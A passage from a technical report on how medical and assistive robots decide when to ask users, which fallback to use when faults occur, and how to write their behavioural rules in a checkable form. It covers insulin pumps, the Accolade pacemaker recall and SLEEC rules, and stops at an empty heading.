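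A difference of only 0.04 in average burden had such a large effect because the fitted models exaggerated it. For a robot that always asked, the model fitted to data from people without limitations predicted that burden would fall from 0.5 to about 0.23 over a session, while the model fitted to data from people with limitations and therapists predicted a rise to 1.0. The first model was fitted to 4,272 ratings and the second to 705.

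The weight on burden also mattered. Banerjee and colleagues scored each method with 70% of the weight on success and 30% on burden, and for disabled users LinUCB-QG scored no better than always asking or never asking. When they raised the weight on success to 80%, the robot asked about 80% of the foods and its success rate rose to 0.560. The user is the obvious person to choose this weight. A woman who wants her dinner hot may choose differently from one who wants to talk to her sister while she eats, whatever their disabilities.

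Giving a robot input can still be a severe burden. Stefik (2024) notes in *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* that someone with severe disabilities who directly controls a feeding robot's movements may need 45 minutes to pick up and eat one bite. He quotes feeding-robot researchers who warn that partly autonomous systems need more input from users, who find it hard to give through the devices available to them. Making each question easier to answer seems better than asking fewer questions. A robot could propose tilting the fork and wait for a nod instead of asking the user to describe a method.

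Some measures of success could lead designers to build systems that ask too few questions. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that ask for clarification, divides accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that asks one question at every step and is always right therefore scores 0.50, while one that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. This ranking would be dangerous for a robot that fetches medication, though it may be acceptable for one that fetches cushions.

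A robot can also adapt to how a particular person responds. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot's estimate of the chance that its human partner would help fell to 5% after two refusals. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The explanation mattered as much as the number of requests. A patient who repeatedly refuses may also be tired or becoming ill, so a care robot should consider telling a carer as well as asking less.

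Other systems try to avoid the question. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a household robot that interprets ambiguous requests using the person's actions in the past five minutes, her activities over the past week and her last five requests. This saves her from explaining which cup she means, for example, but it requires a camera to observe her at home. *Control Without Control* (2026) examines two systems that respond to users' indirect cues, and finds that they reduce workload while preserving a sense of control, which is valuable but does not give users a way to refuse.

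### Asking when several options remain plausible

LinUCB-QG compares margins of error, but its developers cannot promise how often the robot will be right. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes such a promise under certain conditions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a system called KnowNo, in which a language model plans a robot's next step. KnowNo works as follows:

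1. The developers collect example requests and label the right action for each.
2. For each example, the language model proposes several actions and gives each one a confidence score. The developers record the score of the right action.
3. They choose a cutoff low enough that the right action passed it in the required share of the examples. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th highest of the recorded scores.
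4. Given a new request, the robot keeps every action that scores at or above the cutoff. If only one remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.25 and a man says, "Bring me my tablets." If the model gives a probability of 0.55 to his blood pressure tablets, 0.30 to his painkillers and 0.15 to everything else, the robot asks which of the two he means. If it gives 0.80 to the blood pressure tablets, no other option can reach the cutoff, so the robot fetches them.

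KnowNo guarantees a probability of at least 1 − ε that the right action is among those the robot keeps, where ε is the error rate the developers accept, even if the model's confidence scores are poor. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. The robot chose the right plan 87% of the time with help from a person, compared with 62% without help, and it asked for help in 67% of cases. In a test without the robot, a weaker language model also met the target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

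The guarantee holds only on average over many requests, so the robot could do well on common ones and badly on the rare ones that matter most. It also requires new requests to resemble the examples, but a patient's needs may change after a stroke or a new prescription. It assumes that the person answers the robot's questions correctly, which a confused patient may not do. Finally, it does not cover mistakes in seeing or handling objects. Because of such mistakes, the robot in Ren and colleagues' kitchen completed only 76% of tasks, although it had the right plan for 87%.

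It also treats all errors alike. A 90% target, which *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) also uses for language models answering medical questions, allows one failure in ten, whether the robot brings the wrong mug or the wrong medicine. A care robot would need a much stricter target for medicines and would have to ask more often to meet it.

Medical researchers have since applied the method to diagnosis and prediction, where the equivalent of asking is to refer the case to a person instead of giving a definite answer. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used it to predict preterm birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. The set of predicted outcomes included the true one close to 90% of the time, as intended. But 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes, so they could not be wrong and did not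 help the clinician. All the errors were therefore in the 27.3% of cases with a single prediction. If the overall error rate was 10%, more than a third of those definite predictions were wrong.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting the error rate among the answers that a language model actually gives. This is a better target for a machine that acts on patients, because patients need to know how often it is wrong when it acts without asking.

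Averages can still hide poor results for some patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites studies in which medical models rarely withheld an answer when it mattered clinically, and in which withholding answers harmed people with under-represented conditions. It also cites evidence that conformal guarantees weaken when new patients differ from those in the calibration data. Checking the error rate separately for each group would reveal some of these failures, though a rare condition may have too few cases to check.

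When an AI system cannot determine what to do, it also has to choose what to ask and whom. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes MediQ, a medical system that asks follow-up questions to fill in missing information. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide whether to refer a case, then chooses a human expert based on the kinds of mistakes each has made before. A home-care robot could similarly ask its owner whether she wants tea, but ask a pharmacist whether two of her tablets are safe to take together.

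### How a question changes the answer

Designers often assume that a clinician who receives a case from a machine will decide as well as without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They handled three cases alone and six with an AI system. For about half of the clinicians, the system hid the predictions most likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

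Without AI, the clinicians missed 31% of the treatments that patients needed. They missed 42% when the system deferred to them and 41% when it showed them wrong predictions. Deferring did lead to less unnecessary treatment than showing wrong predictions. Clinicians gave 41% of unneeded treatments when the system deferred and 55% when they saw its wrong predictions, compared with 40% without AI.

Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly. The study also used written cases, and clinicians may take more care with a patient in front of them.

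The human's error rate, e in the off-switch game, can depend on how the machine asks. If a robot phones a nurse and reports only that the patient is breathing normally, the nurse may give too little thought to a possible broken hip. The robot should also say which injuries it could not check for.

People also need to understand why a machine is asking. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested a robot that explored an area and learned when human help would be most useful. Compared with simpler rules, its requests improved exploration and reduced the supervisor's workload. But supervisors trusted fixed-threshold alerts slightly more, probably because they could see what triggered them, such as the robot stopping. Similarly, a patient may accept a less efficient robot if she can predict when it will interrupt her.

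### When there is no time to ask

Some devices must act too quickly to ask the user first. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) designed software for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The device must predict whether the user is about to reach, grasp, pour or cut, and start helping within a fraction of a second. If it mistakes a tremor for a reach, it could push the user off balance.

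The software acts only if its confidence in a prediction is at least τ, a threshold set by the designers. Otherwise, the device follows the user's own movement. This rule is useful only if the confidence figures are accurate. The software predicted the next action correctly about 40% of the time, but its confidence initially differed from its accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points. Gaus and colleagues corrected the confidence figures using separate recordings, which reduced the gap to about 4 points without changing the predictions. If the gap is at most ε for every prediction the device acts on, those predictions will be right at least τ − ε of the time. For example, if τ is 0.80 and ε is 0.04, they will be right at least 76% of the time.

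Gaus and colleagues simulated the device's use by replaying recordings of ordinary kitchen activities. On a cautious setting, the device helped about a quarter of the time, and nearly 80% of that help was right. On a more generous setting, it helped about half the time, and 65% of the help was right. They did not test the device on patients, whose tremors may make the confidence figures less accurate.

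Their rule works without asking the user anything because following her own movement is safe whenever the software is uncertain. If she is reaching for a cup and the software holds back, the worst result is that she reaches without help. But a machine that is supporting her weight cannot simply let go when its software becomes uncertain.

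## Choosing a fallback action and switching to it

Suppose a lifting robot has a woman halfway between her armchair and her bed when one of its motors starts to overheat. It cannot drop her or leave her hanging in the sling for long. The least harmful action is probably to lower her slowly onto whichever is nearer and call someone. Ten seconds earlier, before it took her weight, the robot could have just stopped. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback for each stage of a treatment and make sure the machine switches to it while that fallback can still work.

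### Six kinds of fallback

Most fallbacks are a version of one of six actions, and each can protect one patient and injure another.

| Fallback | Where it does little harm | Where it can injure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the treatment | A pain-relief pump when the patient shows signs of overdose | A ventilator |
| Hold still | A surgical instrument gripping a cut artery | A fork in the mouth of someone who starts coughing |
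| Withdraw | An ultrasound probe resting on the skin | An instrument hooked behind an organ |
| Return to a fixed programme | An insulin pump that has lost its glucose readings | A pacemaker whose patient needs individual settings |
| Hand over to a person | A surgical robot with a surgeon at the console | An insulin pump whose user is asleep |
| Carry on | A ventilator whose display has failed | An insulin pump that was correcting a high reading |

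The right fallback can also change within one robot's job. For *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024) made videos of situations that leave a home robot unsure what to do. In one, the robot goes to fetch a user's medicine, finds several boxes, and pauses to ask which to bring. Pausing does little harm unless the medicine is urgent. In another, the robot reaches a user who is facing away and does not answer, and after a while it leaves. Benali and Caleb-Solly point out that this user might be asleep, need waking for a dose of medicine, or be unconscious. Leaving is suitable if the user is napping, but it is the worst of the six fallbacks if the user is unconscious. They suggest that the robot sense breathing and heart rate to find out.

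### Insulin pumps

Stopping is a poor general fallback for an insulin pump because both too much and too little insulin cause harm. Too much can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and a pump supplies only the fast-acting kind. A few hours without it can therefore cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

Closed-loop insulin systems return to a preset background rate when they fail. More generally, FDA says that a drug-delivery device that loses its sensor can notify the user and switch to an "open-loop" mode, which delivers a predetermined amount without responding to the patient.

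Some invented numbers show why the preset rate is a sensible compromise. A woman's glucose is 140 mg/dL when her sensor fails. Her pump was giving 1.5 units of insulin an hour, her preset rate is 1 unit an hour, and each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL. Ignoring the delay before insulin takes effect,

change in glucose = (units needed per hour − units given per hour) × hours × 40

The pump cannot determine how much insulin the patient will need over the next two hours. The table gives her glucose at the end of that time.

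| Insulin she needs | Pump stops | Preset rate | Pump carries on at 1.5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units an hour | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| 1.0 units an hour | 220 | 140 | 100 |
| 1.5 units an hour | 260 | 180 | 140 |

The preset rate keeps her within the usual target range of 70 to 180 in all three cases. Carrying on works best if her needs stay high, but it takes her to 60 if they drop, for example after exercise. The preset rate is safe only for a limited time. If she needs 0.5 units an hour, it takes her to 60 after four hours, so she should check her glucose with a finger-prick test and replace the sensor before going to sleep.

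The best fallback also depends on what the pump did just before the fault. If it gave a large correction dose ten minutes earlier, most of that insulin has yet to act, and the preset rate adds to it. FDA recommends that designers consider limiting the total amount delivered over time, including the part the body has not yet responded to. If the sensor is working and shows glucose falling quickly, the danger is low glucose and the pump should suspend insulin, so it needs at least two fallbacks.

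### Machines in the mouth or inside the body

A feeding arm can simply stop if something goes wrong before the fork reaches the lips. Once the fork is in the mouth, a rigid arm that holds still can hurt a person who coughs or jerks her head. Stopping at 3 newtons, as the bite-transfer robot described earlier did, prevents a harder push but leaves the fork in her mouth. Withdrawing along the path of entry is usually better. If she has bitten down, however, pulling could damage her teeth, so the arm should loosen its joints to let the fork move with her head, wait until she opens her mouth, and then withdraw. The arm also needs a way to hold up its own weight in a power cut, because it could fall on her if it went limp.

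Withdrawal is simpler for a robot that moves an ultrasound probe over the skin, since backing off a few centimetres rarely hurts anyone. But in *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions*, Qin, Dang and colleagues (2026) list recovery from failure among the main obstacles to using these robots in clinics. They argue that for doctors to rely on its scans, a robot needs validated ways of detecting failures and recovering from them, as well as the ability to press, move and follow a path safely. If the robot backs off and then resumes in the wrong place, for example, it may miss a lump in the patient's thyroid.

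Choosing a fallback is hardest for surgical robots because every option can injure the patient. Withdrawing an instrument blindly can tear tissue. Letting go may release a bleeding artery. Holding still keeps the artery closed, but the patient's body still moves against the instrument with each breath. Pausing and handing control to a surgeon who is already watching is usually the least harmful choice, if the surgeon takes over promptly.

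SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot described earlier, could also correct itself and try again. The upper layer of its software uses camera images to choose the next step and outputs it as an instruction in ordinary words, which the lower layer turns into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the upper layer issues a correction, such as moving one arm to the left. The robot clipped and cut a duct and an artery without human help, although it took longer than an expert surgeon.

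The robot can retry a missed grasp but can't undo a cut in the wrong place, so it has to check that it has the right duct before it closes the scissors. Retrying only added time in those tests, but in a living patient, a pause during bleeding might do more harm than the original error. The eight successes are good evidence that the robot can recover from small mistakes, but weak evidence about when it should stop and call a surgeon.

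### A monitor and a simple backup

Nobody can test a complex controller in every situation a patient might present, especially if it uses machine learning. Engineers can still limit the harm it does by adding a monitor and a much simpler backup controller. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. The complex controller runs the treatment.
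2. At each step, the monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the patient safe if it took over now.
3. If the answer is about to become no, the monitor switches to the backup.

The backup controller can provide mediocre treatment because it only has to prevent serious harm, but it must be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. They must also verify the monitor and any sensor or pump that both controllers share, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller never makes a mistake.

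The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Suppose a patient's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, suspending insulin takes 30 minutes to work, and glucose must stay above 70. Then

switching point = lowest safe glucose + rate of fall × time the backup needs

which is 70 + 2 × 30 = 130. If the monitor waits until glucose reaches 100, it will drop to 40 before the suspension takes effect. A monitor that checks only whether glucose is above 70 offers no protection, because a patient at 75 and falling is already beyond the backup's help.

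The switching point depends on how fast glucose is falling. It is 100 mg/dL for a fall of 1 mg/dL a minute and 160 mg/dL for a fall of 3 mg/dL a minute. A careful designer also allows for sensor error and the time between readings. If the sensor can read 10 mg/dL too high and sends a reading only every five minutes, the switching point for a fall of 2 mg/dL a minute rises to 70 + 2 × 35 + 10 = 150 mg/dL.

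Each allowance makes unnecessary switches more common, since many falls in glucose level off by themselves. A monitor that always assumed the fastest possible fall would suspend insulin so often that the patient would get little benefit from the complex controller. The pump needs a separate rule for switching back. If it suspends insulin at 130 and resumes at 131, it could alternate between the two controllers every few minutes, so it should wait until glucose is clearly stable or rising.

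The backup should suit the fault and not rely on the failed part. The backup mode in a widely used family of pacemakers met neither requirement.

### The Accolade pacemakers

Boston Scientific's Accolade family includes ordinary pacemakers and devices that coordinate the two sides of a failing heart. All of them have a backup called Safety Mode, which keeps pacing the heart if critical components fail.

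Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) traced a problem to batteries in some pacemakers built before September 2018. The way some workers processed one battery component left too much lithium salt in it, which could raise the battery's internal resistance as it aged. The battery could still power pacing, but its voltage briefly dropped when the pacemaker drew more power to exchange data with a clinic's equipment by radio. If the voltage dropped too far, the pacemaker reset itself, and three resets within 48 hours triggered Safety Mode. FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* says that nobody can reverse the switch to Safety Mode, so the patient needs an operation to replace the device.

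About 70% of the switches happened while staff were checking the device in a clinic, making routine safety checks the most common trigger. But a clinic was also the best place for a switch, because staff could respond if pacing failed.

Safety Mode has the same settings for every patient, and doctors cannot change them. It paces at 72.5 beats a minute but withholds a pulse when it detects a natural beat. To detect beats, it measures the voltage between the tip of the lead in the heart and the metal case in the chest. This method, called unipolar sensing, also picks up signals from the chest muscles, and Safety Mode uses a very sensitive setting, so the pacemaker can register muscle activity as heartbeats and stop pacing. A patient whose heart beats adequately on its own may come to little harm, but one who depends on the pacemaker may faint or die.

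In this mode, the device also stops coordinating the upper and lower chambers of the heart, which may worsen heart failure in patients who need that coordination. The stronger pulses can make muscles twitch. They also drain the already impaired battery faster, so it may not last the three months that the device normally reserves for arranging a replacement. During the replacement surgery, tools that cut with electric current can interrupt pacing, and so can lifting the case out of the chest, because the case is part of the circuit.

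Many pacemakers have a simpler backup. When a doctor holds a magnet over the device, it paces steadily regardless of what it senses. *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes a small pacemaker, the Nanostim, that does this and returns to its previous settings within five seconds after the magnet is removed. Safety Mode disables this backup. Doctors also cannot reliably identify which patients are at risk from muscle signals by asking them to tense their muscles.

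Safety Mode may still be a good response to other faults. Unipolar pacing, for example, needs only one working wire in the lead, so it can continue when another has broken. But Safety Mode was a poor response to a battery that could not power the radio, because it stopped using the patient's individual settings, which still worked. Heart Rhythm Alliance, a charity, describes Safety Mode as only a bridge to replacement.

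FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* (May 2026) has the latest count of injuries and deaths. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) has an earlier count of how often devices had entered Safety Mode because of the battery.

| Date of count | Source | Reported events | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Boston Scientific | 697 confirmed malfunctions in about 203,000 affected devices | 2 |
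| Early 2025 | FDA | 832 injuries | 2 |
| September 2025 | Boston Scientific | 1,360 switches to Safety Mode in about 1.84 million devices | 2 |
| March 2026 | FDA | 2,557 serious injuries | 4 |

The last figure is nearly twice the number of switches counted six months earlier. Early replacement was the most common outcome, so many of the injuries may be extra operations rather than pacing failures. The risk was small for most patients, but about 3.3% of devices in the worst-affected group entered Safety Mode within ten years. Boston Scientific also cites a study of US veterans' hospitals, in which 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode had a major complication, such as fainting, a fall with injury, a pause in the heartbeat or death.

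The main remedy was software, released by Boston Scientific in August 2025, that gave the pacemaker a better fallback. The software tests the battery every day with radio bursts lasting a few milliseconds. If the battery's resistance is elevated, the software alerts the clinic. If the resistance keeps rising, the pacemaker turns off its wireless link before the resets can begin. Pacing continues with the patient's own settings. The daily test shortens the battery's life by about a day per decade.

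The new software had two faults. It left on some automatic radio signals, which could still trigger Safety Mode. The software could also misclassify a healthy battery as failing when a magnet was nearby and turn off the wireless link, which ended remote monitoring. FDA reports that a March 2026 update fixes both problems and that all Accolade devices should receive it.

For certain patients who depend on their pacemaker and have no remote monitoring, a clinic check with a handheld wand can still trigger Safety Mode if the battery has three years or less left. The battery alert may also be too sensitive and lead doctors to replace devices too early. Boston Scientific is working on another update.

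### False switches

A false switch puts a machine into its fallback when it should have carried on. To keep pacing going, some pacemakers change from sensing between two points on the lead to unipolar sensing if they measure a suspiciously high resistance in the lead. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* describes a series of these switches, which clinicians at first did not understand. They changed the settings back, but in five patients the pacemaker switched again on the same lead. As a result of the switching, electrical noise interrupted pacing in some patients, and two who had long pauses needed early surgery.

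The threshold formula used earlier for acting on a patient's silence also gives the probability of a fault at which a machine should switch to its fallback. Suppose a missed fault does 99 units of harm. If a false switch does 1 unit, because the machine can switch back in a minute, the machine should switch once the probability of a real fault exceeds 1%. If a false switch does 25 units, because undoing it requires an operation, the threshold is about 20%. A machine can use both thresholds by switching to a temporary fallback on slight evidence and to a permanent one only on much stronger evidence.

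Making some switches permanent can protect the patient, since a faulty computer could endanger them each time it returns to normal operation. Allowing a few returns and then requiring a clinician's approval would limit that risk. A permanent switch also makes more sense when the fault affects the treatment itself. The resets in the Accolade pacemakers, by contrast, were evidence of a weak battery rather than of faulty pacing.

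### Alarms that nobody answers

A machine that sounds an alarm also needs a safe action to take until help arrives, because the alarm does not treat the patient. An insulin pump can continue at its preset rate, a ventilator has to keep ventilating, and SEDASYS stopped the drug during its most serious breathing alarms.

FDA recommends that manufacturers consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the controls, and what training they need. The calculation of when to switch should include the user's reaction time. Suppose eating sugar starts to raise glucose after 15 minutes. If a patient's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, an alarm at 100 mg/dL is early enough to keep it from falling below 70, provided she eats at once. If she is asleep and takes 20 minutes to wake up and find juice, the alarm has to sound at 70 + 2 × 35 = 140. Suspending the insulin automatically could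 wait until 130, so in this example relying on the patient requires an earlier switch.

The alarm must also reach someone who can act on it. According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), doctors could identify Safety Mode only through remote monitoring or at an office visit. Boston Scientific advised a check at least every 12 months, so a patient without remote monitoring could have spent most of a year in Safety Mode before anyone noticed.

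The latest update has a similar gap. If the pacemaker turns off its wireless link because of the battery, the monitoring system puts the patient on a "Patient Not Monitored" list after 14 days instead of sending a specific alert. The clinic will find out only if somebody checks the list. The delay matters less than before because the patient keeps her normal pacing in the meantime.

### Handing over to someone unprepared

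A person who has watched a machine work well for hours may be badly prepared to take over from it. The FDA warns that users of automated devices can become complacent, trust the device's information without checking it, lose track of the patient's condition and forget skills they no longer practise. A law that requires a human supervisor does not ensure that the supervisor will be ready when the switch happens.

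A closed-loop device can also hide the problem that is making a handover necessary. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a device adjusts a drug to keep her blood pressure normal. The device gives more and more of the drug, so her blood pressure looks fine and no alarm sounds. When the pump reaches its maximum rate, the pressure falls, and the nurse takes over a patient who has been getting worse for an hour. Without the device, the falling pressure would have alerted the nurse much earlier.

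FDA's guidance recommends showing users how much treatment the device has delivered, and warning them when the device approaches its limits or has been at its maximum for longer than expected. In this example, a warning when the dose doubled would have been more useful than an alarm when the pump reached its limit.

When a device switches to its fallback, FDA recommends telling the user why it switched, the patient's recent vital signs, how much drug was delivered and how to fix the problem. A surgeon who takes over from a robot also needs to know which instruments are holding tissue. The robot should keep its grip until the surgeon confirms that she has control, because an artery could bleed if the robot releases it while she thinks it is still held.

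Switching back to automatic control needs the same care. If a patient injects 4 units of insulin by hand while her pump is not working, the pump may treat her high glucose again when it restarts. The FDA recommends prompting users to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. A tired patient may forget to enter it or get the amount wrong, so the pump should also restart cautiously.

### What the standards require and leave open

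FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is the most detailed of the three main documents on fallback, but it is not legally binding. It recommends that manufacturers:

- design the device to detect unsafe conditions and tolerate faults
- make sure that a fallback mode does not get in the way of a user who is trying to take over
- notify the user of the switch and the reason for it
- record every switch, so that investigators can work out what went wrong
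- test whether users can actually do what the fallback requires of them

The guidance does not specify which fallback to use for which treatment, or how early to switch. It also gives no specific recommendations on controllers that use machine learning, which the agency asks manufacturers to discuss with it.

IEC 60601-1-10 is an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. FDA took its definition of a fallback mode from this standard and recommends following the standard's clause on fallback modes, which is part of the requirements for specifying the equipment. The definition covers only detected faults, so it leaves out a feeding robot that works properly but cannot tell whether the user wants another bite.

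IEEE 7009 (2024) covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in general. It describes methods for developing fail-safe mechanisms and for testing how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Its wider scope makes it more relevant to a home-care robot, which may not count as a closed-loop medical device. But because it is not specific to medicine, designers still have to work out which state is least harmful to a particular patient.

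The Accolade case shows how much that choice matters. Safety Mode had many of the features these documents call for, since it detected repeated resets, entered a known state and alerted clinicians connected to the device. It failed some patients because it used the same settings for everyone. FDA's guidance notes that safe responses differ between patient populations, but it came out five years after the affected batteries, and it warns that implants may need additional considerations. A manufacturer that follows it still has to find out which patients its fallback would harm, and there may be too few of them to show up in an ordinary trial.

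## Writing defaults and exceptions as checkable rules

Once designers have chosen a default, they have to write it and its exceptions precisely enough for software to follow. Clinicians, lawyers and patients also need to be able to read these rules, since few of them can check program code. SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, are an attempt to meet both needs. They read almost like ordinary sentences, but their fixed form lets software search them for mistakes before a robot uses them.

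### The form of a rule

A SLEEC rule has the form "when trigger then response, unless condition then other response". The "unless" clause is a defeater, which suspends or replaces the rule's normal response. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses a standard example about a healthcare robot. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them, unless she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. A second defeater applies if she is highly distressed.

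| State of the user | What the robot does when she asks for open curtains |
|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens them |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Keeps them closed and tells her why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens them |

The last row reflects a judgment that relieving severe distress matters more than privacy. Because this judgment has its own row, a patient who disagrees with it can ask the designers to remove that row.

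"Unless" can be ambiguous when a rule has several exceptions. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, unless she did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she wants to do. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

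In this version, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold, so a patient who completes every repetition and then feels chest pain would see the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid interrupting sessions when a patient merely lacks motivation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. Calinescu and colleagues' description of the rule format appears to let any exception apply by itself, in which case the same rule would call the nurse. A clinician who approves a rule needs to know which reading the software uses.

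### The rule for a person on the floor

The ALMI robot is a prototype with a wheeled base and an arm. It helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a pasta dish, responds to falls, and calls emergency support if there is a fire. One of its sample rules requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The rule for falls has four parts.

| Part | Text of the rule | Meaning |
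|---|---|---|
| Trigger | when HumanOnFloor | The robot detects a person lying on the floor |
| Response | then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | It must call for help within four minutes |
| Exception | unless (not humanAssents) | The response changes if the person does not agree to the call |
| Replacement | then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | The robot must not call for four minutes |

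Capitalised names such as HumanOnFloor refer to events, which happen at a particular moment. Names such as humanAssents refer to measures, which the robot can check when it needs to. Each name has to match something the robot can detect or do, so writing a rule can reveal that the robot lacks a sensor or a skill.

The exception should protect people who refuse help, but it also covers anyone who is unconscious. Calinescu and colleagues point out that the robot can never call for help for an unresponsive person, although getting help in an emergency is one of its main purposes.

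Their repair adds a measure called userResponsive, so the exception applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. To test responsiveness, they suggest that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use perception software to check for a reply. They also shorten the ban on calling, for a different reason.

| Person on the floor | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
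| Responds but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The bottom row now matches the earlier calculation, in which silence from someone on the floor was a strong reason to call.

The shorter ban deals with a clash between the fall rule and the smoke rule. Suppose a woman falls while cooking and tells the robot not to call anyone. One minute later, her pan sets off the smoke alarm. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute after her fall, but the original fall rule forbids one until the fourth. The robot has to break one of them. With times measured in minutes after the fall, it cannot obey both rules if

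time of smoke alarm ≤ length of ban − time allowed for the smoke call

If the ban lasts four minutes and the robot has two minutes to make the smoke call, the rules clash whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. (Calinescu and colleagues mention a three-minute ban when they explain the clash, but their rule sets four minutes. The rules clash either way.) If the ban lasts one minute, the robot is always allowed to call for at least one of the two minutes after an alarm that follows the fall.

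The repair does not remove every clash. The formula gives one minus two, which is minus one, so the rules still conflict if the alarm sounds between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called. This could easily happen if the woman hurries to a smoking pan and slips. A robot that calls as soon as it detects smoke would avoid the problem, but the smoke rule allows it to wait. It would be safer to write that the ban does not apply once a smoke alarm has sounded.

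### Two ways to check the rules

Calinescu and colleagues used model checking to find the clash with the smoke alarm and satisfiability checking to find the fault that affected unconscious people.

In model checking, software turns each rule into a timed process, which describes the order in which events may happen as a clock ticks. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) presents a framework that applies this method to SLEEC rules. The model checker runs two processes side by side and explores the sequences of events they allow. It reports a conflict if a robot cannot always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other. Because it compares rules in pairs, it can miss problems that arise only from the whole set.

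Satisfiability checking treats all the rules as one logical formula, and software searches for a possible history of events that makes the formula true. Developers can add something the robot should be able to do, and the rules are too strict if no history satisfies the expanded formula. They can also add something the robot should never do, and the rules are too weak if some history satisfies the expanded formula. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of four kinds of fault.

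| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Conflict | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it to open them for 40 |
| Redundancy | A 30-minute limit adds nothing if two other rules together already ensure that the curtains open within 20 |
| Over-restriction | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, although its designers want it to stay for at least 30 |
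| Insufficiency | "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" removes the duty to open them but does not forbid it |

Because 10 + 15 is only 25 minutes, the robot must always leave at least five minutes too early. This over-restriction is easy to miss because calling support and then leaving both sound reasonable.

Calinescu and colleagues classify the fault in the fall rule as over-restriction, too. Satisfiability checking could find it only after somebody specified that the robot should be able to summon help for an unresponsive person, and that such a person cannot assent. A team that never thought about unconscious people could have run the same check and found nothing wrong.

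In nine case studies, Feng and colleagues used satisfiability checking to find 62 problems in 233 rules. Eight people, some with no technical background, wrote the rules for systems such as care robots, factory robots and drones that look for diseased trees. When the software finds a problem, it highlights the rules responsible so that a lawyer or an ethicist can help fix them. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a later version with clearer explanations, which its developers tested with four people from different fields. The test is encouraging but thin evidence that people without technical training can use it.

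Neither method determines which of two conflicting rules should take priority. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) checks the rules for a set of body sensors that monitor a patient's vital signs. The software found a conflict if the patient narrowed her consent while the sensors were tracking her outdoors, because one rule required outdoor tracking to stop and another required it to go ahead.

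Two specialists in software requirements and the system's engineer met without any patients to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking. The rules no longer conflict, but a patient who asks for less tracking may still be tracked outdoors.

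### A late call

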